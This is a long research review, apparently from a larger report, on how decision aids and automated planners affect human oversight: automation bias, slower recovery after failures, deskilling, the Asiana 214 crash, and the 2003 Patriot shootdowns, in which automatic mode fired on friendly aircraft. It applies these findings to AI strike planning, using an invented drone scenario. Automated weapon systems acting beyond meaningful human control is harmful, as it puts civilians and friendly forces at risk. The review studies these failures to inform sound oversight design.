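If the problem comes from showing a favoured option on the screen, software that only organises the facts (an information aid) should do less harm than software that ranks or selects actions (a decision aid). In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared the two in an air-defence task. Participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them, with help that was sometimes wrong. Some received information about a target's status, and others a recommendation about its identity. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong status information did.

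*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes that study and a more extensive one by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). The later experiment simulated the military "sensor to shooter" process, which runs from detecting a target to attacking it. Participants looked at a map of enemy units, friendly units, artillery and a headquarters. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it.

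The information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. Rovira and colleagues also tested three decision aids. One ranked every pairing, another showed its top three, and the last showed only its top choice. The decision aids' recommendations were correct 80% or 60% of the time.

When the advice was right, all the aids made people more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the one that gave the single best choice helped most. Good recommendations also helped people decide faster, which is much of the reason armies want such software. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but did not fall with the information aid. It fell more with the aids that were right 80% of the time than with those that were right 60%, which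 fits the evidence on complacency in monitoring.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to who evaluates the options. An information aid shows the raw data and leaves the evaluation to the user, who therefore has an independent judgement when the software is wrong. They add that users of a decision aid may stop creating or exploring alternatives. That may well happen in open-ended planning, but it can't explain much of this result, because the aid that ranked every pairing already showed users all the options. People still did badly, apparently because the software had put the options in order for them.

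The finding also helps explain the mixed evidence on whether more delegation means less checking. Even the simplest of the space-capsule aids gave a diagnosis, and it caused about as much complacency as the others. All three of Rovira's decision aids caused serious errors. The most harm may come when an aid moves from organising facts to recommending an answer, with smaller effects from further automation. In the invented strike, the sharpest change would then come when the software moves from displaying information about the district's buildings to naming one of them.

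The value of a decision aid then depends on how often it is right. Suppose that, with correct advice, people choose well 95% of the time using a decision aid and 85% of the time using an information aid. With wrong advice, the figures are 45% and 80%. The decision aid gains 10 points when it is right and loses 35 when it is wrong, so the two aids perform equally well when the advice is right about 78% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds generally, and the case for decision aids grows stronger as they become more accurate. However, this calculation treats every error as equally bad. A planner with an excellent average could still be the wrong choice if its rare mistakes tend to fall on crowded buildings.

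Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend automating the gathering and analysis of information, to a very high level if necessary. Unless the software is perfectly reliable, they want only moderate automation for decisions where lives are at stake, with a person involved throughout and making the final choice. Not all fielded weapons follow this pattern. By their account, the US missile-defence system THAAD is highly automated in collecting information, analysing it and selecting a decision, while a person keeps control over carrying the decision out.

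The two kinds of aid are harder to tell apart in practice than in a laboratory. Software that labels a building "ammunition store" has only supplied information, but the label may settle the operator's decision. The choice of which 20 of 2,000 buildings to show may settle it too. An information aid that hides its judgements in this way could easily lose the advantage that Rovira and colleagues found.

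### Matching missiles to missions

The engineer Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied planning aids for real weapons. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, which she wrote with Mitchell and Sheridan, summarises two of her projects among a much wider set of cases.

Cummings and Bruni (2005) showed military personnel two displays for allocating missiles to missions. The simpler display listed missile capabilities and mission requirements in detail, and its software did only basic filtering. The more advanced one presented the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow down the possible solutions. Users generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but they felt that the graphical one did not give them enough detail to understand the problem completely. These results are preliminary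 and record opinions, not how many bad allocations people accepted, but they suggest that the tool reduced work by removing details that users wanted.

In the other project, Cummings and Guerlain (2004) had operators supervise 8, 12 or 16 Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that can change targets in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether events came quickly or slowly. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The missile operators were not steering by hand, so there is a limit to how many missiles one person can manage even through high-level planning and supervision. The experiment bears on how much time operators would have to look for a better plan, though it did not test whether they accept a poor one.

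Cummings and colleagues also draw on accidents that they did not study experimentally, including the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In their reading of the nuclear accident, operators faced hundreds of alarms in a very short time, concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the evidence that didn't fit. The pilots who looked only for faults in the western route behaved similarly. But no computer had proposed the operators' wrong explanations, and an account written after an accident cannot show what the same crew would have done with a different display. The accident illustrates the danger of overload but provides little evidence about automation bias in planning.

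### Letting the person plan first

One remedy is for the operator to draft a plan first and the software to then look for faults in it. Smith et al. found that early suggestions can have this influence, so a computer that withheld its own plan until the operator had one should distort the comparison less. Layton's drawing tool partly followed this order, because the pilot proposed every route and the computer calculated its consequences.

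The study also showed that drawing routes by hand can take longer and produce worse routes. On the Oakland flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. On the way to San Antonio, two pilots each made six attempts at a route, and another went around the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the reasonable western route. An eight-minute delay that is tolerable for an airline may be too long for a drone crew trying to catch a moving launcher.

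A tool that criticised plans could have warned the pilots about the headwinds, but it might not have kept them out of the gap between the storms. If it treated the forecast as certain, as the planner did, it would have approved the eastern route no matter who drew it. Layton and colleagues therefore suggested a separate alert for routes that pass too close to a developing problem, or software that does not propose such routes. Either would need to reason about uncertainty, which their planner could not do.

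Layton and colleagues also proposed showing the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. Rovira found that showing three options protected people no better than showing one, but those options were listed in order of preference. Showing a northern and a southern route without ranking them might work better. Still, Layton and colleagues cautioned that people could fixate on the options the computer offered and miss a better plan.

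*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which performance was significantly worse when people and software generated options together than when either did so alone. An army could still accept the delay of joint planning for strikes near homes or hospitals, and let the software propose a plan first when the worst outcome is wasted fuel. It would have to decide which missions belonged in each group before the software processed them.

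Operators may not welcome the extra work either. Layton's pilots liked the software, and one praised it by saying, "It's like delegating responsibility." They had some reason to be pleased, since on three of the four flights every plan they chose, with any of the tools, was acceptable. On the last flight the pilots disagreed about what counted as a good plan. A third of them chose to go south of a storm, which took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel than the computer's northern route but kept them out of the storm's path. No calculation could show which pilots were right, because they differed over how much to value safety. Commanders face the same kind of choice when they weigh civilian harm against military gain, and if planning software shows them only one route, that choice is already built into it.

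### When the plan changes on the way

No enemy exploited a bad choice or tried to deceive the software in any of these planning experiments. More importantly, the pilots' work ended when they picked a route. One accepted a northern route but said he would watch the thunderstorms, and another chose a western route knowing he might have to change it later. The experiment stopped before either could do so. Rovira's participants likewise chose which unit should attack but did not have to manage the battle that followed.

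Smith and colleagues noted that people tend to start with a loose plan and fill in the details as they see how things turn out, whereas the computer planners of the time worked everything out before acting. People who draw a route themselves know why each leg is there, so they have some idea of what to reconsider when the wind shifts. People who accept a computer's route may not, although none of these studies tested this.

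Software that revises its own plans raises a further problem, because the operator has to judge each revision against a plan already under way, often while doing other work. Chen, Barnes and Kenny, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, simulated a military mission in which an operator managed four ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that changed the robots' plans as events unfolded. Suppose the planner in the invented strike sends the drones around a new radar site ten minutes before they reach the warehouse. The operator can see that the new route avoids the radar, but has only ten minutes to notice that it also takes the drones over the building where the families are sleeping.

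## Taking control back: awareness after a failure and skill after years

An operator has ten minutes to notice that the new route is dangerous, work out what lies beneath it and choose a better one. According to the third claim, someone who only approved the plan will be slower at this than someone who made it. That person may also no longer be good at making plans after years of only approving them. Researchers have much more evidence on the slower response than on the loss of skill.

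### Slower decisions when the software stops

Researchers were already divided in the 1970s over whether people who watch a machine notice its failures later than people who run it. A review by MITRE, a US research organisation, describes findings from that decade that seemed to favour automatic control. It also describes five years of experiments by Kessel and Wickens, who consistently found that people who only monitored a machine were slower to detect failures and recover from them. A person controlling a machine by hand may feel it respond oddly before any display shows a fault, but people planning missions get no such cue.

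In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris extended the question from control to decision-making. In their study, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, people made navigation decisions for a car journey. One group had no help. The others used an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. Depending on the group, the system recommended an option and left the choice to them, acted once they agreed, acted unless they vetoed it, or acted without their input. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without help.

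Endsley and Kiris timed those decisions. They also measured situation awareness by asking about the facts and about what the facts meant for the journey. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand throughout, and they understood the situation less well. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. But people who had used automation knew the basic facts about as well as everyone else, so they had evidently been looking at the information. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working on a problem to taking in a finished solution.

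This weakness is different from complacency, and more checking would not necessarily fix it. An operator could open every image of the industrial estate and remember what was in each without having thought about what the washing lines mean for a drone that has to turn back early.

The same loss of awareness could be harmless on one mission and fatal on another, depending on how much time is left. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator who planned the drones' route needs one minute to notice a problem, one to understand it and three to find another route, or five in total. An operator who only approved the route needs three minutes to notice the problem, five to understand it and three to find another route, or eleven in total. Both would find another route in time if the drones were 20 minutes from the families, but only the operator who planned the route would if they were ten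 minutes away.

### Better awareness, slower recovery

A later experiment by Endsley, with David Kaber, gave a more awkward result. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gave an early account of it, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* followed in 1999. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They were rewarded for each box they eliminated and penalised for each one that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

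Kaber and Endsley divided the work into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations from manual control to full automation. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times at random, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

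| Arrangement | Generated options | Selected one | Carried it out | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | More boxes handled than by hand |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer, from a queue | More boxes handled than by hand, but poor recovery |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed and better understanding, but poor recovery |
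| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding than by hand |

Delegation does not always reduce awareness. The students who let the computer choose a strategy understood more than those who did everything by hand, and they reported less workload. Kaber and Endsley thought that choosing a strategy on top of everything else had left the other students too little time to take in what was on the screen. The advantage appeared only on questions about what the situation meant, which is the kind of awareness that had suffered in 1995.

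But awareness did not guarantee a quick recovery. Students in the automated decision-making condition understood the task well, but they were slow to take control back and handled fewer boxes once they had it. The same was true of batch processing, in which students chose every target themselves and queued them for the computer. Kaber and Endsley thought queuing had shifted the students' attention from current events to future targets. A headquarters that uses an AI planner may well want its officers to think ahead, but an officer already working on Thursday's strikes could struggle to take back control of Tuesday's.

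The students' good understanding may not carry over to planning, because automation that frees attention improves awareness only if people spend that attention on the same task. The students still looked at the same boxes when they no longer had to choose among them, but an operator who no longer has to choose a target has no particular reason to look at the buildings in the district, and may be given three more missions to supervise in the time saved.

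### Eighteen experiments together

Individual experiments had conflicting findings, so researchers pooled them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them co-wrote. DOA stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, means that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails.

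For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions twice, once by how much the automation did and once by how people performed, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
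| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. Situation awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two, one of which was the experiment with the coloured boxes. The scores also record only the direction of statistically significant differences, not how many seconds people lost or how many mistakes they made, which a commander would need to know.

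The researchers assessed awareness by questioning people directly and by counting omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness. Dekker's complaint about circularity partly applies here, since a person who follows bad advice then has poor awareness by definition. The evidence on recovery is less open to this objection because it comes from how people performed once the automation was gone.

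By far the largest loss came when the software went from analysing information to selecting actions. In experiments that compared conditions on both sides of this boundary, the score for a return to manual control was −0.90. Rovira's experiment had suggested the same boundary.

The score of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured a return to manual control. Both came from the same group in Berlin. One was the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which students had trouble when they lost the most automated aid. The two results agree with each other, and they fit the sensible explanation that people remember and understand a situation better when they have had to choose what to do about it. However, the researchers picked the boundary after they had seen the data.

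### Leaving the pilot the last step

If choosing actions keeps people involved, a designer might automate everything except the final decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested a similar design with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots flew along a set path, responded to warning lights and gauges, and searched the ground for targets. In one condition, they did all of this by hand. In a second, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon. In a third, the computer also released the weapon.

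Pilots flew more accurately with either form of automation than with none, but they reacted to the lights and gauges faster when they kept control of the weapon than when the computer did everything. Automating the last step should have freed their attention for other work. But Hancock had told the pilots that they must still monitor the automated targeting, and he suspected that being responsible for an action one cannot control is stressful.

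Hancock concluded that pilots should retain the decision to release weapons. This conclusion is useful because it rests on performance rather than ethics, but it comes from a dozen mostly civilian pilots in six-minute trials. The trials also measured something narrower than control, since a pilot can react quickly to a gauge without understanding the target. A pilot who releases a weapon at whatever the computer has identified is close to the person with a "go" button whom Simmons-Edler and colleagues described. The computer also chose the wrong weapon only once per automated trial, so there is little evidence about how well pilots would catch its mistakes.

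### The challenge from the nuclear control room

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, argued that the evidence for the lumberjack effect was weak for complex work. They tested for the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. A computerised procedure system helped crews test the plant's pressure-relief system. The crews worked by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close.

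Crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse, and they had better situation awareness on the measure that Jamieson and Skraaning used. The two researchers therefore wrote that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

The central objection in the reply from Wickens and colleagues is that the procedure system kept working and helping the crew after the valve failed. There is no reason to expect good help with a fault to make people worse at dealing with it. A proper test would have taken the system away or made it give wrong instructions.

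This distinction matters for AI planning because both kinds of failure happen in war. A new radar site is like the stuck valve, a change in the world that a working planner can help the operator handle. If families move into a warehouse and the planner doesn't notice, the planner itself has failed. The nuclear result gives some reason to think that skilled crews with highly automated tools can cope with the first kind of failure. It provides very little evidence about the second, which is the kind critics of goal-level tasking fear.

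Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They noted that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures. The operators also reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down.

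Their complaint about statistical power is weaker. With only eight crews in each arrangement of the experiment, a real loss of awareness could have gone undetected, but a small sample does not readily explain why awareness improved. If the critics are right about the measure, that would also explain the improvement, and the question is open. Wickens and colleagues accept this, agreeing that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators doing complex work and calling for more research like Jamieson and Skraaning's.

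Part of the disagreement is about research methods. In the slides for their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, Jamieson and Skraaning list nuclear simulator studies going back to 1997. In a response to Kaber, they write that human factors models had done little to predict the results of such studies, and that they prefer to build prototypes and test them in realistic work. An army could use this approach without taking sides, by timing how quickly its officers recover when its planner fails. Wickens was still teaching the trade-off in a 2021 lecture to NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, which also covered the benefits of making an aid's workings visible to its users.

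### What Endsley recommends

Critics of goal-level tasking can find plenty of support in Endsley's work. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley signed as the service's chief scientist, lists lower situation awareness and the resulting loss of performance among the main challenges that about four decades of experience with automation had revealed.

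Yet neither document rejects delegation. *Autonomous Horizons* foresees people and software passing control of tasks, and even whole vehicles, back and forth, but keeps human decisions on the use of force as a fundamental requirement. In the 2018 slides, Endsley places ways of controlling a machine on a scale from manual to "goal-based control", and lists goal-based control among the things crewed and uncrewed aircraft will need to work together. The conditions are demanding, because the system has to be robust and the operator has to see its goals, plans, how well it is doing and what it will do next.

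On this view, a person can give a general order and stay aware of events if the planner's explanations are good enough. This hope is reasonable, and the coloured boxes show that people can understand a situation in which a computer makes the choices. But handing control back and forth requires the operator to be ready to take over when the software can no longer do the task, and the conundrum puts that ability in doubt.

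### Sixteen airline pilots

In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues published *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a study of 16 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was. Pilots also struggled to decide which navigation step came next and to recognise that an instrument had failed.

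This is a problem for mission planning, where nearly all the skill is mental. An officer who leaves routes and targets to an AI planner loses practice in keeping track of a situation and working out what to do next, and has no physical skill to fall back on. An army that tested its operators only on flying a drone by hand might not notice the decline.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier tests of the same 16 pilots, so they could not observe anyone getting worse. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. But pilots whose minds wandered more often while they flew with the automation on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and think along with it. That is encouraging for supervisors who follow one aircraft, but less so for an operator who approves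 dozens of plans a day, or for one who joined a unit after the planner arrived and, as Bainbridge had feared, never learned to plan without it.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. They studied how well doctors did without the software after getting used to it.

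Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 in a trial where the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

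If exposure to AI caused the drop, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and it had no comparison group of centres that carried on as before, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Workload is an obvious possibility, because the study covers 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

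Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a higher rate than without AI in the same months but lower than before AI was introduced. The published figures fit two explanations. The doctors may have got worse at finding adenomas, with the software making up about half of the loss, or something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection both with and without it.

Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised thousands of times. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people used to such support may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a change of habit, perhaps from searching the whole picture to waiting for the software to mark a spot. A bad habit might disappear after a few weeks of working unaided, while a lost skill needs retraining. An army that misjudged which problem it had would discover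 the mistake only when jamming cut off its planner.

Neither study followed the same people for years, so the evidence for long-term skill loss comes from 16 pilots tested once and 19 doctors observed for six months. Both groups were worse at noticing and judging than one would want, but the researchers could not rule out other causes in either case. To get better evidence, an employer would have to test people before introducing the software and regularly afterwards, and compare them with a group that kept working by hand. Few organisations do this, perhaps because they buy the software to replace manual work.

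### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three passengers died. The pilot flying had almost 10,000 hours of experience but was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye.

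The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead because of the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. With those settings, the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, switched to a mode that did not hold it, and nobody in the cockpit noticed. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, and began to abort the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

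In its 2014 report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and the autothrottle worked together to control speed, and had unintentionally switched off the speed control. It attributed this to the system's complexity and to weaknesses in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. It thought the crew had failed to watch the airspeed because of expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

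The autothrottle worked as its designers intended, but the crew misunderstood what it was doing. That kind of failure is harder to notice than a blank screen. An operator could make the same mistake with an AI planner, for example by assuming that it was still applying a limit on civilian harm after a change of objective had replaced that limit with a default.

This accident involved both timescales. The crew had seconds to recover, and the airline's habits had shaped how ready they were. Asiana encouraged its pilots to make full use of automation and did not encourage them to fly by hand on passenger flights. The investigators believed that with more manual practice in the 777, the pilot would probably have recognised that the speed was falling and added power. A single crash with so many contributing causes cannot show how much the lack of practice mattered. The investigators also saw a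 case for more automation. The 777 had a function that could activate the autothrottle when the speed fell too low, but it did not work in the mode the crew had entered. They estimated that if it had worked, the autothrottle would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have been enough to prevent the crash.

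## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a weapon that took over by degrees

The Asiana pilot believed that the autothrottle was holding his speed, but it was in a mode that didn't control speed. Ten years earlier, during the invasion of Iraq, an American officer made a similar mistake with Patriot missiles. He told his units to get their launchers ready, without intending to fire. The units were in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready, and the missile killed a US Navy pilot.

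The weapon was the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that had shot down a British aircraft less than two weeks before. Over about 20 years, its software came to handle most steps of an attack. The Patriot was still not an AI planner, because nobody gave it a goal and left it to plan a mission. But researchers inside and outside the Army have documented how its software took on more of the work, and few weapons have a history detailed enough to test the fourth claim, that each success leads an organisation to hand over more, often without anyone deciding to.

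### What the computer does and what the crew does

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where two operators watch a screen. The radar tracks an object, and the software classifies it by how it flies, where it came from and whether it follows the rules for friendly aircraft. The screen then displays a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. The operators add what they know from outside the battery and apply the rules of engagement, which state when they may fire. The remaining steps depend on the mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017).

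| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and classification | Computer | Computer |
| Outside information and context | Crew | Crew |
| Firing | Only if the crew authorises it | Computer, unless the crew stops it |
| Missile in flight | Crew can abort | Crew can abort |

If the crew does nothing, the computer fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. An operator can therefore flip a switch to turn a Patriot battery from a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, or back.

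John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentifying a target is much more likely. Automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. Hawley accepts that some of this is unavoidable, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to direct every step.

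### Three incidents in less than two weeks

The Army sent its Patriots to the 2003 war to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

Late on 22 March (23 March in Kuwait), two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into what followed. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The symbol marked the second Tornado, which had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. The battery sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly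 aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

The crew could check little in that minute. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF, "identification friend or foe") had an encrypted mode and a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes for the simpler one. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

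The challenge was also a poor way to check the symbol on the screen. The software counted a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the crew's main evidence for the classification, the lack of a reply, had also helped produce it. Unlike Skitka's students, the Patriot crew had no reliable gauge to consult, and their check wrongly supported the classification.

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing* that he destroyed it without hurting anyone, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports only that he bombed a radar.

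After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would then fire by themselves. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and shot it down, killing the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

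The Defense Science Board describes the second shootdown slightly differently, saying that the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Commanders had required a human decision before the system could enter automatic mode. In either version, this safeguard failed because the people making that decision knew it as getting ready, when it was now the decision to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight.

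Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. These errors were frequent relative to the number of engagements but rare relative to the number of flights, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose, for illustration, that they did so two million times and that the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in every million observations. Crews would then have seen two false missiles along with nine real ones. So even when software almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, nearly one in five of the alarms a crew has to judge can be false.

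### Supervisors without a picture of the battle

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question did not surprise Hawley, who had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. He later published a version of the paper with two colleagues.

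In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argue that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one. An operator deals with one target after another, while a supervisor plans, instructs the computer, watches it, steps in when it fails and learns from the result. To step in usefully, the supervisor has to understand how the computer reaches its conclusions and what is happening in the battle. The leftover tasks that Bainbridge described are a poor way to gain either kind of understanding.

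The Army trained its crews for the old job, and after the Gulf War of 1991 it accepted less experienced crews and gave them less training, much of it rote drill. Bode and Watts (2021) note in their study of air-defence systems, *Meaning-less Human Control*, that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. The British inquiry considered the lieutenant's crew fully trained, but added that their training had covered generic threats and not false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He wrote that the official requirement for human control could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

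Hawley's explanation deserves more weight than most accounts written after an accident, because he had described the danger 11 years earlier. An Army investigator told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Still, the paper predicted a kind of error, not these two events, and Hawley is vouching for his own prediction. The laboratory evidence that people are slow to take over also fits the Tornado case imperfectly. Those experiments measured how well people used the information they needed, but even an expert crew would have had no transponder signal from the Tornado, the same missing links and only a minute to act.

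Better training could also have helped by teaching the crew that the symbol might be false and that a short wait was worth the risk, even though waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right. The British inquiry thought that if they had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

The Army later taught crews how to question a classification and added oversight to the decision to fire. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

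### A silent transponder and other causes

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown listed so many contributory factors that over-trust is only a small part of its account. The Ministry of Defence's summary also indicates how much difference the board thought most of these factors made.

| Factor | What was wrong | Difference it made, in the board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado's transponder | A fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed | A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the attack |
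| Firing doctrine | Crews learned to engage early and trust the system | After a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
| Communications | Equipment still in transit | With a wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Simpler IFF mode | Battery lacked the codes | Made the accident more likely |
| Classification rules | Covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | Contributed; the rules should have fitted the known threat from Iraq |
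| Flight routes | Planners ignored where the Patriots could reach | The Tornado might have taken another route |

The American investigation focused more on the aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the failed transponder had caused the misidentification and that the crew had followed existing procedures. That finding is compatible with the British one but leaves out most of what the Army could have changed. Transponders sometimes fail, so the rest of the system has to allow for that.

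If Hawley is right that the system in the F/A-18 shootdown was tracking a missile that did not exist, a working transponder on the aircraft would not have prevented the launch. The battery was also in contact with its headquarters, which gave the order that led to the launch. Both shootdowns began when the software falsely reported a missile to people the Army had trained to believe it. That makes over-trust a more plausible common cause than the transponder or the missing radio links, although both crews also had little time.

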